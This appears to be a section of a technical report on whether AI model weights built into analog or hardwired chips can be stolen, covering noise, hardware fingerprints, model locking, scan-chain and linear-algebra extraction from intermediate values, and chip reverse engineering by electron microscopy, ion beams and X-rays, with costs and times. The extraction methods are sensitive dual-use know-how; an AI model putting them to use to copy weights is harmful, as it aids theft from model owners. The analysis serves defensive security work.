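Recalibration does not have to expose every cell. Karfakis and Gupta correct the average effect of drift in their phase-change simulations with one multiplier per layer. A chip could measure its total response to a fixed test input and adjust that multiplier internally, without outputting the measurement. Rewriting drifted cells is riskier because it requires the intended values, so either the chip reads and corrects its own cells or someone supplies the original file again.

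### Language models on analog arrays

The language models that researchers have run on real analog chips are far smaller than those they have simulated.

| Model | Weights | Test | Score | Digital reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 7.1 million | Phase-change chip | 1.8% below reference | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | Simulated phase-change noise | 40.9% | 45.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | Simulated phase-change noise | 66.2% | 70.0% |
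| Phi-4 | 14 billion | Simulated resistive memory | 72.2% | 74.4% |

ALBERT is a transformer that uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, which is why it could fit on one chip. IBM's researchers stored its 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million phase-change cells, using four cells per weight. IBM had earlier spread a larger model, for transcribing speech, over five chips. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports that the model's 45 million weights were stored in more than 140 million cells, and that some of the calculations were done off the chips. In 2022 Mythic, a company that develops analog processors, presented a flash chip that could hold about 76 million weights and demonstrated it by recognising human poses in images. The IBM and Micron prototype holds about 24 million weights, and its builders tested it on image classification.

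The results for Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3-mini come from *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), which used noise measurements from a real 64-core phase-change chip. Adding this noise to the unmodified Phi-3-mini lowered its average score by 8 percentage points. Training the model further, with random errors added to its weights and the largest weights clipped, reduced the drop to 3.8 points, including the effect of coarse converters. The extra training used 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the original amount, but still took 96 GPUs about 230 hours.

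A few unusually large values force a converter to cover a wide range, which leaves it too coarse for the small values. Karfakis and Gupta address this without retraining. They multiply each grid of weights by fixed matrices that spread the large values across many cells, then reverse the effect digitally. In their simulation, this raised Phi-4's score from 27.0%, close to guessing on tests with mostly four possible answers, to within 2.2 points of its normal score. Smaller language models recovered less well.

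A third approach switches between analog and digital arithmetic while the model runs. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) reports a 45% reduction in the estimated computing resources used, with a rise of about 8.2% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper used a simple mathematical model of noise and left tests with hardware measurements for later.

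These designs also keep part of the model out of the analog array. Karfakis and Gupta run the input layer, the output layer and the attention calculations digitally. In Llama-3.2-1B, the input and output layers share one table of 128,256 by 2,048 weights. These roughly 263 million weights, about a fifth of the model, would need conventional storage and protection.

### Does noise hide the weights?

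A thief may be able to copy a model from analog cells despite their imprecision, because the owner often intends each cell to have one of a few values and the thief can round each measurement to the nearest one. For example, if 16 levels are 2 microsiemens apart, the owner might intend a cell to be at 24 microsiemens, programming might leave it at 24.5, and the thief might measure 24.7. Rounding to the nearest level gives 24, which removes both the programming error and the thief's measurement error.

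Rounding fails when the total error exceeds half the gap between levels. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gap is Δ, the chance of error for a level with neighbours on both sides is

$$P = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 2 microsiemens and a standard deviation of 0.5, the thief gets about 4.6% of these weights wrong, nearly always by a single level. A standard deviation of 0.33 reduces this to 0.3%, and a standard deviation of 1 raises it to 32%.

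Drift makes the rounding harder, but a thief can correct for most of it. If every conductance has fallen by a tenth, the cell that began at 24 measures 21.6 and rounds to 22. Thousands of readings will cluster around evenly spaced values, and the thief can estimate the common factor from the spacing. Dividing 21.6 by 0.9 restores 24. Differences in drift between cells remain as noise.

A thief cannot recover the original weights by rounding if the owner programs a continuous range of values, as in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations. But the thief does not need them, because the owner's chip itself works with the imperfect conductances in its cells, and an accurate map of those conductances would work about as well. The map adds only measurement error, which the thief can reduce by averaging repeated readings, although slow fluctuations average out less well than fast ones.

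Training a model to tolerate analog noise also helps a thief, who could then run the stolen model on a GPU instead of another analog chip. When Büchel and colleagues rounded their noise-trained Phi-3-mini to 4 bits per weight for use on digital hardware, it scored 66.6%, slightly above its score with simulated analog noise. *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks on neural-network hardware, distinguishes recovering a model's exact weights from obtaining an approximate copy that behaves similarly. Analog noise mainly hinders exact recovery, but an approximate copy is usually enough to make a theft worthwhile.

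### Fingerprints in the hardware

The random differences between chips also help the defender, because a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns them into a fingerprint that nobody can reproduce by manufacturing another chip. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes a crossbar PUF in which the chip applies a chosen pattern of voltages and compares pairs of column currents, with each comparison giving one bit. The chip can use these bits as a key and regenerate them when needed, so it never has to store the key.

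Encrypting the weights with the key is awkward. RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard* explains that conventional memory encryption assumes a chip will read out data and decrypt it before computing, whereas a crossbar computes directly on the stored conductances. An encrypted conductance would give the wrong current, so some designers scramble the positions of the weights instead.

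In Rahman and Burleson's circuit, a secret key determines which physical row receives each input. Someone who measures the cells learns the conductances but not which inputs they belong to. There are about 2<sup>109</sup> possible keys. In simulation, using weights that did not come from a trained model, the scheme added less than 10% to power use and delay. The owner still has to store the key securely. The scheme also does not protect against someone who can send inputs through the working scrambler, because the scrambler directs each input to the correct row.

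*Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data* (2025) describes RePACK, a Peking University design that uses an on-chip PUF to rearrange the data in a resistive array. Its developers built the array and put the complexity of undoing the rearrangement at 5.77 × 10<sup>75</sup> for 128 columns, comparable to guessing a 252-bit key. RePACK requires no extra clock cycles.

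Another approach makes the chip's randomness part of the model. Park and colleagues measured commercial flash chips and used the results to simulate a network with four hidden layers. A deliberately weak erase leaves some cells in one layer more conductive than others, in a pattern unique to the chip. This pattern provides the layer's weights, and training fits the other layers to it. The network classified heartbeats into five types with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers combined the trained weights with another chip's random layer, accuracy fell to about 20%, no better than guessing.

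The position of this layer makes a large difference. In tests on handwritten digits, it gave the best balance as the second layer. Putting it first made the original network less accurate, and putting it third left a copied network working too well. It is unclear how this would carry over to a language model with dozens of layers.

When the network is idle, the chip overwrites the random layer so that all its cells look alike. Another weak erase brings the pattern back. Repeating this cycle changed the conductances, and a network that used ordinary pairs of cells lost much of its accuracy. A version with one active cell per weight remained stable for 10,000 cycles.

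*Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* reports tests of a heartbeat monitor built on a manufactured chip. The chip decrypts its model during the multiplication, partly with analog keys that come from differences between its transistors. A clone scored below 40% even when the attacker had the digital keys and the encrypted weights.

However, the random layer is "unclonable" only in the sense that nobody can make a second chip with the same one. Anyone who can measure the layer while it is active can copy its values into ordinary software. The low scores for copied models apply to a thief who lacks those measurements. Park and colleagues' approach also makes more work for the owner, who has to train the other layers to work with each chip's random layer. That is manageable for a small heartbeat classifier, but much less so for a language model on thousands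 of chips.

### Locking a stolen file

Hardware can also make a copied file of weights less useful. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes training a model with a secret key stored in trusted hardware, so that the model's owner could publish the weights without giving away a working model.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested two kinds of lock against a thief who has the weights but no authorised hardware. Their hard lock transforms the weights with a key based on the machine's physical properties. One such key, the number of clock cycles that a GPU takes for certain operations, has less than 20 bits of randomness. For a small image classifier, guessing a key of b bits takes about 1.3 × 2<sup>b</sup> seconds, so a thief could try every 20-bit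 key in 16 days. The pattern that SRAM cells form when they power up has more than 256 bits of randomness, which is too many to guess, but existing GPU firmware does not give access to it.

A soft lock involves training a model to work well in only one configuration. One image classifier was 90% accurate with 16-bit floating-point numbers, but its accuracy fell by 62 percentage points with 8-bit integers. A thief can get around the lock by imitating the authorised configuration. In a test with the language model OPT, doing so reduced the speed from 3,505 tokens a second to 1,865. A thief who did not pay to train the model would probably accept running it at about half speed.

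The hard lock is stronger, but the machine reverses the transformation when it loads the model. From then on, the weights are in the machine's memory in usable form, as they are on a server that has decrypted an ordinary file.

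## Whether the chip has any way to output its weights

A chip with built-in weights does not need a command that returns them, so its designer can leave that command out. Leaving it out is not enough to satisfy the first premise, because a test port or a data link can also export the weights. Even if the chip never outputs the weights themselves, it may output intermediate results from which someone can calculate them.

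### Four meanings of "sealed"

Someone who calls a chip sealed may mean that no command returns its weights, that nobody can read them physically, that nobody can duplicate the chip, or that the weights are useless on other hardware. A chip can have any one of these properties without the other three.

| Property | A device with only this property | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No command returns the weights | A mask-ROM chip with no read command or test port | Photograph the layer that holds the bits, then run the model on a GPU or manufacture a second chip |
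| Nobody can read the weights physically | A GPU in a case that cuts the power when someone opens it | Take over the server, copy the weights from the GPU's memory and load them into another GPU |
| Nobody can duplicate the chip | A flash chip with a random layer, whose cells anyone holding it can measure | Measure the cells and imitate the chip in software |
| The weights are useless elsewhere | A laptop with a model file that works only with a key in separate trusted hardware | Copy the file or the whole disk, but not use the model without the key |

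If the weights were useless elsewhere, it would not matter if a thief copied them, but this is difficult to achieve when an untrusted processor has to compute with them. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) divide a model between a trusted computer and a cheaper device that they assume a thief controls completely. The trusted computer keeps a small part containing most of what makes the model useful, while the other device does most of the arithmetic. When they fine-tuned the exposed part, as a thief might, they recovered only some of the model's original performance.

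The two machines have to exchange intermediate results, which could reveal the protected weights. The trusted computer therefore adds random noise to its results before sending them and removes the noise's effect later. The noise has to be unpredictable every time. If a system mixes its noise from a small fixed set of patterns, an attacker who learns the patterns can filter out the noise. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in systems that prepare their noise in advance.

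Another scheme, ArrowCloak, disguises the weights before sending them to an untrusted GPU. A protected processor adds a shared secret vector to the weight vectors, shuffles them, and later corrects the GPU's results. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks this scheme by exploiting a mathematical regularity that remains in the disguised weights. A hardwired chip does not have to send disguised weights to another processor, but its manufacturer must still test it.

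### Scan chains

A fault deep inside a chip may not affect its ordinary outputs for many steps, or at all. Designers add scan chains to find such faults. A chip stores its working state in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit between clock ticks. In test mode, the scan chain connects the flip-flops in a line, and each tick moves every bit one place along it.

With a chain of four flip-flops, a tester could shift in the bits 1011, run the chip normally for one tick, and then switch back to test mode. During that tick, the chip's logic would replace 1011 with its own result, perhaps 0110. Four more ticks would push that result out through a pin for the tester to check. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes the usual connection, a five-pin port called JTAG, with pins for the clock, mode selection, reset, data in and data out.

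Attackers can use the same access to extract secrets. Researchers have demonstrated scan-chain attacks on chips running the DES and AES ciphers. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Scan is NOT Secure* warns that test access also endangers the contents of read-only memory. If bits from a mask ROM pass into flip-flops during operation, a scan chain that includes those flip-flops can output them even if the chip has no read command.

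Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, extended these attacks to neural networks. Their attacker works for an outside company that tests chips. The attacker can switch between normal and test modes, knows how the network is arranged, and has worked out each flip-flop's position in the chain. The chain only has to output the results that each layer passes to the next, not the weights themselves.

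Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The attacker finds an input that makes the total positive, changes that input slightly, and divides the change in output by the change in input. In one of Potluri and Aysu's examples, the output stays at zero until the input passes 0.61. Raising the input from 1.4 to 1.5 would raise the output from 0.0303 to 0.03415. Dividing 0.00385 by 0.1 gives the weight, 0.0385, and subtracting 1.4 × 0.0385 from the first output gives the bias, −0.0236.

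For later layers, the attacker uses the weights already recovered to choose inputs that activate one unit in the preceding layer, or a few when one is not enough. This isolates one unknown weight at a time. Finding such inputs requires a constraint solver. A week-long random search through more than 10 billion candidates failed.

Potluri and Aysu tested the attack on a software simulation of an accelerator. On their largest network, which had 100,480 parameters, about 43,000 queries recovered every parameter to within 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. An earlier attack that used only final outputs needed about 3 million queries and was far less precise. Their networks were tiny compared with language models, and they left quantized weights for later work. The method also relies on units that output exactly zero, which many language models do not use. However, an attacker who can scan the values going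 into and out of a layer's multiplication can recover the weights with ordinary linear algebra instead.

### Testing a chip with secret weights

The simplest defence in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* is to leave the scan chain unconnected when packaging the chip. The company that tests the bare chip still has access to it before packaging, and an operator may want to test the chip again after years of use. *A Survey on Security Threats and Countermeasures in IEEE Test Standards* notes that tests at the factory and in the field depend heavily on detailed access to the chip.

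Some defences for cipher chips erase the working state when the chip enters test mode, or disconnect the secret key during a test. These defences protect hardwired weights less well, because the weights are part of the circuit being tested. A tester can still query a layer by shifting in its inputs, running the logic and shifting out the result, even if the chip erased its working state beforehand.

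A test can detect a wrong weight only if its result depends on that weight, but the full result does not have to leave the chip. The chip could generate its own test inputs, compress all the results into a 64-bit signature and report only whether the signature is correct. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight contains 32 billion bits, so one signature could reveal almost nothing about it. The test sequence would have to be fixed, because an attacker who could stop it after each step could learn about the results one by one.

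Reporting only pass or fail would make manufacturing harder, because factories use the location of faults to reduce the number of defective chips. In ordinary scan testing, the test company receives a list of expected results that the designer calculates from the weights. That list might be enough to reconstruct some of the secret weights without access to a chip. For in-memory chips, designers also need to block access to the weights through the circuits that set each cell and read it back.

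### Solving for a layer's weights

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs x by a grid of weights W to produce outputs y = Wx. Suppose an attacker does not know the four weights in a two-by-two grid but sees the layer process two inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

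The top row gives a + 2b = −1 and 2a + b = 4, so a = 3 and b = −2. The bottom row gives c + 2d = 9 and 2c + d = 6, so c = 1 and d = 4. The attacker did not have to choose the inputs, but the two inputs had to be linearly independent. If the second input had been (2, 4), twice the first, its outputs would have added no information.

For a layer with n inputs, the attacker needs n independent input-output pairs. Placing the inputs side by side as the columns of a grid X, and the outputs as the columns of Y, gives

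$$W = YX^{-1}$$

Recovering the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs therefore takes 4,096 independent input-output pairs, however many outputs the layer has. If it also has 4,096 outputs, these pairs determine all 16.8 million weights. Each token that passes through the layer supplies one pair, so a text of about 3,000 words could be enough.

Rounding makes each equation slightly wrong, but an attacker can fit the weights to extra pairs and then round each weight to the nearest allowed value, as with a crossbar. Ordinary text may produce inputs that vary little in some directions, which leaves the weights poorly determined there. Those errors would matter less to a thief who wanted to run the model on similar text.

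Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They studied systems that keep the weights encrypted but let the user's computer carry out the steps between linear layers, because those steps would be slow under encryption. To hide the weights, these systems shuffle the intermediate values before sending them. Even 100 values have more than 10<sup>157</sup> possible orders, so an attacker could not feasibly guess the right one.

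The attacker avoids guessing the order of the shuffled results by making the model process nearly identical inputs. If one shuffled result is (0.31, 2.40, −1.10) and the next is (2.41, −1.09, 0.30), the attacker can match each number in one to the closest number in the other. Once the results are in a common order, the attacker solves for the weights. The recovered rows and columns are in a different order from the originals, but a model that uses them produces the same results. The queries cost about one dollar.

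A user normally cannot make such small changes to text input, because a token can only be replaced with another token, not adjusted by a thousandth. Li and colleagues instead used small random errors in the encryption protocol. A hardwired chip would lack those errors, but an attacker would not need them if the chip sent its intermediate values unshuffled.

### What the host computer can work out

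In Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture, the host computer stores the embedding table, so it has the exact input to the first layer. For each token, the chip multiplies this input by two hardwired grids of weights and returns the resulting key and value.

For a model as wide as Llama-2-7B, the host would need 4,096 tokens with independent embeddings, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Collecting the data would take about three and a half to seven minutes at the 10 to 20 tokens a second that Li expects with an ordinary laptop processor. The host could then calculate both grids, which together contain 33.6 million weights. The host also needs the queries to perform attention, so it could solve for the query grid in the same way. The three grids contain about 50 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

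Li estimates that extracting the weights by physical reverse engineering would cost more than $50,000. The security analysis also considers power and electromagnetic measurements, but not calculating weights from the data that the chip sends to its host. The cost of reverse engineering therefore does not protect these first-layer weights.

Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover because the host may not see those layers' inputs. In Li's account of the data traffic, the host returns the attention result to the chip, which processes it through the rest of the layer and passes the output directly to the next. The host then doesn't see the next layer's input, which depends on a nonlinear step inside the chip. But in Li's description of the pipeline, every layer receives its input from the host. If the chip does work this way, the host could solve for the query, key and value grids in all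 32 layers, which hold about 1.6 billion weights, almost a quarter of the model.

Even if the host received only the first layer's input, an attacker controlling it could also send back arbitrary numbers in place of the true attention results and observe the next layer's keys and values. This would let the attacker study one nonlinear layer at a time, which should be easier than inferring the whole model from its final answers.

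### Links between chips

The 16 chips of the Hardwired-Neurons LPU perform attention themselves and exchange data over CXL 3.0, a standard for fast links between processors. Liu and colleagues arrange the chips in a four-by-four square and split the grids of attention weights among them. To calculate a query, each chip multiplies 720 of the 2,880 input values by its own 720-by-1,024 grid of weights and sends 1,024 partial sums to be added to those from the other chips in its column.

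The chips also exchange the results that form the next layer's inputs. Someone who could monitor the right links would see both the inputs and the outputs of the multiplication. With 720 independent inputs and their outputs, they could solve for that chip's 737,280 query weights in one layer. Splitting the grid reduces the number of input-output pairs the attacker needs from 2,880 to 720.

The same approach should work for the other attention grids. Together these contain about 960 million weights, or 0.8% of GPT-oss 120B. Nearly all the rest, about 115 billion, are in the experts. Each expert stays on one chip, so its intermediate values do not cross a link. An observer could see what goes into an expert and often what comes out, but could not solve for its weights with linear algebra alone, because the expert applies a nonlinear step between its grids.

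Someone who taps an unencrypted link in an ordinary server can copy the weights directly. With hardwired chips, they would see only intermediate values and would have to calculate the weights from those.

These attacks are inferred from the two designs' published data flows. Nobody has manufactured either system, and a real attacker would have to deal with rounding, unknown scaling factors and the hidden inputs of deeper layers. The part of each model that linear algebra would reveal is also too small to run on its own. Still, the attacks show that a chip can leak some of its weights even if no command or link carries them.

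### What has to stay inside the package

Encrypting the links between the Hardwired-Neurons LPU's chips would stop an outsider from reading the values that pass over them. Each chip would also have to verify the identity of the others. Otherwise, an attacker could replace one chip with another device and receive the decrypted values. Encryption would not protect the Immutable Tensor Architecture from its host, because the host has to read the values to perform attention.

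That design would have to move attention onto the chip. Li suggests adding 256 megabytes of memory and says it would hold the keys and values for 2,000 tokens. At Li's figure of 16 kilobytes per layer for each token, the memory would hold only about 500. Reaching 2,000 would require storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16.

Taalas's HC1 already has its cache and adapters on the chip, so it should be able to keep all its intermediate values inside, although the company has not published details of its test access. Larger models are spread over several chips, so intermediate values must travel over links between them. Wccftech reports that Taalas's configuration for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-weight model, uses 30 chips. Giving each chip several complete layers would expose less than splitting individual grids across chips, because an observer would see only the combined effect of many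 nonlinear steps.

A package is sealed, meaning it has no export path, only if it contains the weights, the cache and every calculation between an incoming token and an outgoing one. If the model needs several packages, the links between them have to be encrypted and authenticated. Test equipment should receive only a pass or fail result from a fixed sequence. The embedding table should also be inside the package, even though it is a small part of the model. If the table is outside, the chip has to accept arbitrary lists of numbers, which lets an attacker make tiny changes to the input that ordinary text does not allow.

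## Reading weights out of a chip by opening it

A chip without an export path still contains its weights, and anyone who has the chip can take it apart to look for them. Building weights into a chip therefore protects them only if reading them this way is also too expensive for an attacker. Engineers can already read small memories, so the protection depends largely on how much more it costs to read billions of weights and on what stores them. A photograph can show whether a wire is present, but an ordinary one cannot show how much charge a flash cell holds.

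### From a packaged chip to a list of bits

*In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) divides the work into four stages. Engineers remove the silicon from its package, photograph and strip away one layer at a time (delayering), label what the images show, and derive a netlist, a list of the chip's components and the connections between them.

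Optical microscopes cannot resolve the wires of a modern chip, so the photographs come from a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Each image covers only a small area, and *CRESS* (2026) describes taking up to 1,000 of them for a layer. Software stitches each layer's images together and then stacks the layers, so someone can follow a connection from one layer to the next.

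Delayering is difficult because the surface has to stay flat. If it tilts, part of the image shows the wrong layer. *SAMSEM* (2026), which adapts Meta's image-recognition model to trace metal lines, warns that dust and delayering faults can hide connections completely. It adds that someone reconstructing a netlist can tolerate very few mistakes.

Reading weights should be easier than reconstructing a whole processor, at least in designs that store them in a regular array. Once an attacker understands one cell and works out which position holds which weight, they only have to check the same small feature at each position, billions of times. Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture would take more work per weight, because each weight is an arrangement of adders and shifted wires instead of a value in a memory cell.

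### A student reads a secure chip's ROM

For the master's thesis *Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction* (Politecnico di Torino, 2019), Lanieri carried out the whole process on the read-only memory of a "highly secure chip". Lanieri did the work during an internship at Texplained, a French hardware security company.

In this ROM, a link in the lowest metal layer stands for 0 and a missing link for 1. A script turned each SEM image into pure black and white, found the columns of cells, and checked each position for black pixels. Neighbouring images overlapped by about 20%, so another script could line up their bits.

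Putting the bits in order took more effort. Lanieri photographed the transistor layer and four metal layers, then traced the circuits that select each row and column. Some of the 34 outputs were inverted. A simulation of the circuit then went through every address and returned the memory's contents.

The project took less than three months and cost about €30,000, including materials, machines and expertise. Lanieri gives the ROM's size as 104 kilobytes, but the sizes listed for its four banks add up to twice that. Lanieri does not name the chip or its process node in the thesis, and gives no error rate. The attack scores 28 points under Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations, which puts it in the hardest category. Lanieri, who had no earlier experience of reverse engineering, argues that this rating greatly overstates the difficulty.

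Imperfect delayering left some vias (the small vertical connections between layers) faint or invisible. Lanieri guessed where they were from the repeating pattern around them. This works for the circuits that select rows because their layout repeats, but it would not work for missing weights, since a weight's value is hard to infer from its neighbours.

The recovered data was still encrypted. Lanieri's colleagues had to reconstruct the entire processor to find the decryption circuit, because the layout software had scattered the circuit's parts. They expected to finish within a month. A thief who read the weights from one of the hardwired designs would not need this step, because those chips compute with the weights exactly as the metal encodes them.

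### Implants, antifuses, charge and resistance

Some mask ROMs store bits as differences in doping, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts. These differences do not show up in an image of the metal. According to *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, 2016), researchers showed in 1999 that chemical treatment makes the contents of such a ROM visible under a microscope. *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM* cites later work that distinguished types of doping with a scanning electron microscope. Storing the weights in doping instead of metal would therefore add a preparation step but would not hide them.

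An antifuse is a thin insulator that the chip punctures permanently to record a 1. The puncture is too small to see with an SEM. A more powerful transmission electron microscope can show it, but one laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per specimen, and each specimen covers only one bit or a few adjacent bits. Manufacturers have therefore sold antifuses as a secure place to store keys.

In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) report a much cheaper method. They polished down a Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontroller to expose the contacts of its antifuses, then scanned the contacts with a focused ion beam, which deposits positive charge. If a cell has a puncture, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright. If it doesn't, the charge builds up and the contact stays dark.

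Two antifuses share each contact, so a bright spot means only that at least one of them holds a 1. If the other half of the memory page is blank, which Zonenberg and colleagues consider likely in practice, the image gives the complete key. They needed two test chips and three days to work out the memory's layout. After that, one target chip was enough. An ion-beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars, but university laboratories rent time on one for about $200 an hour.

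The RP2350's antifuses hold fewer than 100,000 bits, too few to store a language model. The result still matters because a designer might use antifuses to store a key that unscrambles the weights.

Flash memory stores charge, which a scanning electron microscope can detect if someone removes the silicon from the back of the chip without disturbing the cells. Courbon and colleagues read 640 bytes from one microcontroller in a 9.5-second image. At that rate, reading a 4-gigabyte model would take one microscope 1.9 years. The beam also disturbs the charge, and on a smart-card chip with smaller cells, the researchers could combine fewer frames before all the cells looked alike. On a third chip, whose cells have one transistor instead of two, they could not easily tell 0 from 1.

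Analog weights would be much harder to read this way. Courbon and colleagues had to distinguish only two states, but the flash cells in the IBM and Micron prototype have 16 levels. A modern flash cell holds fewer than 1,000 electrons, so 16 levels would be less than 70 electrons apart. The prototype also stacks its cells vertically, so a beam aimed at the back of the chip would not reach them all.

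An attacker could read phase-change and resistive cells by placing microscopic probes on each cell and measuring it. Zonenberg and colleagues point out that precise enough probing always works on a memory, because the chip itself has to detect an electrical difference between a cell's states. But probing reads one cell at a time. At one cell per second, reading the 28 million cells that held the small language model ALBERT would take almost 11 months.

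An attacker may not need to probe the cells. Lanieri warns that a focused ion beam can also reconnect a debug circuit that the manufacturer disconnected. If an in-memory chip still works, an attacker could restore a disabled read circuit this way and read the weights electrically. This is probably the main danger of opening these chips.

### What X-rays can see

X-ray ptychography leaves a chip whole, whereas electron microscopy usually destroys it one layer at a time. A beam illuminates overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how the X-rays scatter, and software calculates a three-dimensional image from the patterns. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, list non-destructive imaging of fully intact dies among the method's advantages.

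The method already works on advanced chips. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports imaging part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The scan captured 14,000 resolution elements, the smallest details it could distinguish, per second. In *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, Fattaruso writes that data collection took 40 hours and that a brighter beam could in theory cut this to one hour.

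At that rate, 40 hours of imaging covers about 130 cubic micrometres. A slice one micrometre thick across Taalas's entire HC1 chip is 815 million cubic micrometres. Even if each scan took one hour instead of 40, imaging that slice would take about 700 years. X-ray imaging could help an attacker understand how one cell stores a weight, but it is far too slow to read the whole model.

They also require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *BeST* (2026) used one in Hamburg to image a region of a 40-nanometre microcontroller, after thinning the chip from the back. Laboratory machines are much less capable. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) says the semiconductor industry has no great option for quick, non-destructive, in-house imaging of details smaller than 500 nanometres.

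| Demonstration | Chip and process | Instrument | Time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanieri, ROM | Unnamed secure chip | SEM | Under 3 months in all | Not given |
| Courbon and colleagues, flash | Microcontroller, 350 nm | SEM | Half a day to prepare; then 241 kilobytes an hour | Not measured |
| Zonenberg and colleagues, antifuses | RP2350, 40 nm | Focused ion beam | One day to prepare; then 2,048 pairs of bits an hour | Not given |
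| *Burst ptychography*, chip structure | Commercial chip, 7 nm | Synchrotron X-rays | 40 hours for a small volume | Not applicable |

The flash and antifuse demonstrations used much older processes than the HC1's 6 nanometres, and the process behind Lanieri's ROM is unknown. *From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (2026), a review of two decades of research, finds that academic reverse engineering has fallen behind manufacturing, but this is weak evidence about what an intelligence agency or a chipmaker's own laboratory can do. Lanieri notes that SEMs can already resolve details smaller than a nanometre, so at advanced nodes the microscope is less of an obstacle than preparing a large, flat surface and imaging all of it quickly.

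### How long a whole model would take

The minimum imaging time follows from the area, the pixel size and the speed of the microscope. For n layers of area A, square pixels of side p and a speed of r pixels per second, it is

$$T = \frac{nA}{p^2 r}$$

The pixels must be small enough to show the narrowest wire. According to Liu and colleagues, the older equipment that prints the weight layers of the Hardwired-Neurons LPU can make lines 40 to 45 nanometres wide in one exposure. With 10-nanometre pixels, such a line would be four pixels wide.

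Courbon and colleagues scanned 20 to 40 million pixels a second (25 to 50 nanoseconds per pixel), but the images were noisy at that speed, so they combined many frames. This reduced their average speed to about 83,000 pixels a second. Metal stands out from its surroundings much more clearly than the faint traces of charge they were looking for, so the speed for imaging metal is probably between these two, and nearer the faster one.

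| | HC1: two layers of one chip | Hardwired-Neurons LPU: four layers of 16 weight arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Area to image | 1,630 mm² | 36,700 mm² |
| Pixels | 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| One pass at 40 million pixels a second | 4.7 days | 106 days |
| One pass at 20 million | 9.4 days | 212 days |
| Ten passes at 40 million | 47 days | 2.9 years |
| At the flash experiment's average speed | 6.2 years | 140 years |

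Courbon and colleagues estimate that renting an SEM costs about $100 an hour. At that rate, one pass over the HC1's two layers would cost $11,000 to $23,000, and ten passes would cost ten times as much. One pass for the larger system would cost $250,000 to $510,000. Using several microscopes on identical chips would take less time for about the same total rent.

The pixel size for the HC1 is a guess, because Taalas has not said which two layers hold the weights. If the narrowest features in those layers are 20 nanometres wide, the pixels must be half as wide, which quadruples every time in the HC1 column. But the chip's area, including all its other circuits, works out to about 0.1 square micrometres per weight, so even 10-nanometre pixels would give the attacker about 1,000 pixels per weight in each layer.

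The estimate for the Hardwired-Neurons LPU may also be low. Ten of the LPU's 70 photomasks differ between chips, and some of those ten print the vias that link the four metal layers. The vias may need to be imaged separately.

These times cover only the scanning, not moving and refocusing the sample or the overlap between images. With a 20% overlap in each direction, the microscope must take 56% more images. At 1,024 by 768 pixels, the two HC1 layers would need about 21 million images before any overlap, compared with the roughly 1,000 that *CRESS* describes for a layer. At one byte per pixel, those 21 million images would take up 16 terabytes, which is easy to store but too much for anyone to check by eye.

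Delayering is the largest step that the scanning time leaves out. The attacker has to expose the same layer evenly across a chip nearly three centimetres on a side, and none of these demonstrations did that on an advanced chip. Ion-beam delayering, which *In-Situ Thickness Measurement* describes as increasingly practical for large areas, might help. Until someone tries it on a chip like the HC1, the scanning time is a lower limit on the work.

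### Is $50,000 a realistic price?

Li claims that hardwiring raises the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to more than $50,000, but the paper's own inputs imply a higher figure. Li estimates that reverse engineering a 28-nanometre chip would take three to six months in a facility that rents for $5,000 to $10,000 a day. At those rates, $50,000 would cover five to ten days, and renting the facility every day would cost between $450,000 (90 days at $5,000) and $1.8 million (180 days at $10,000).

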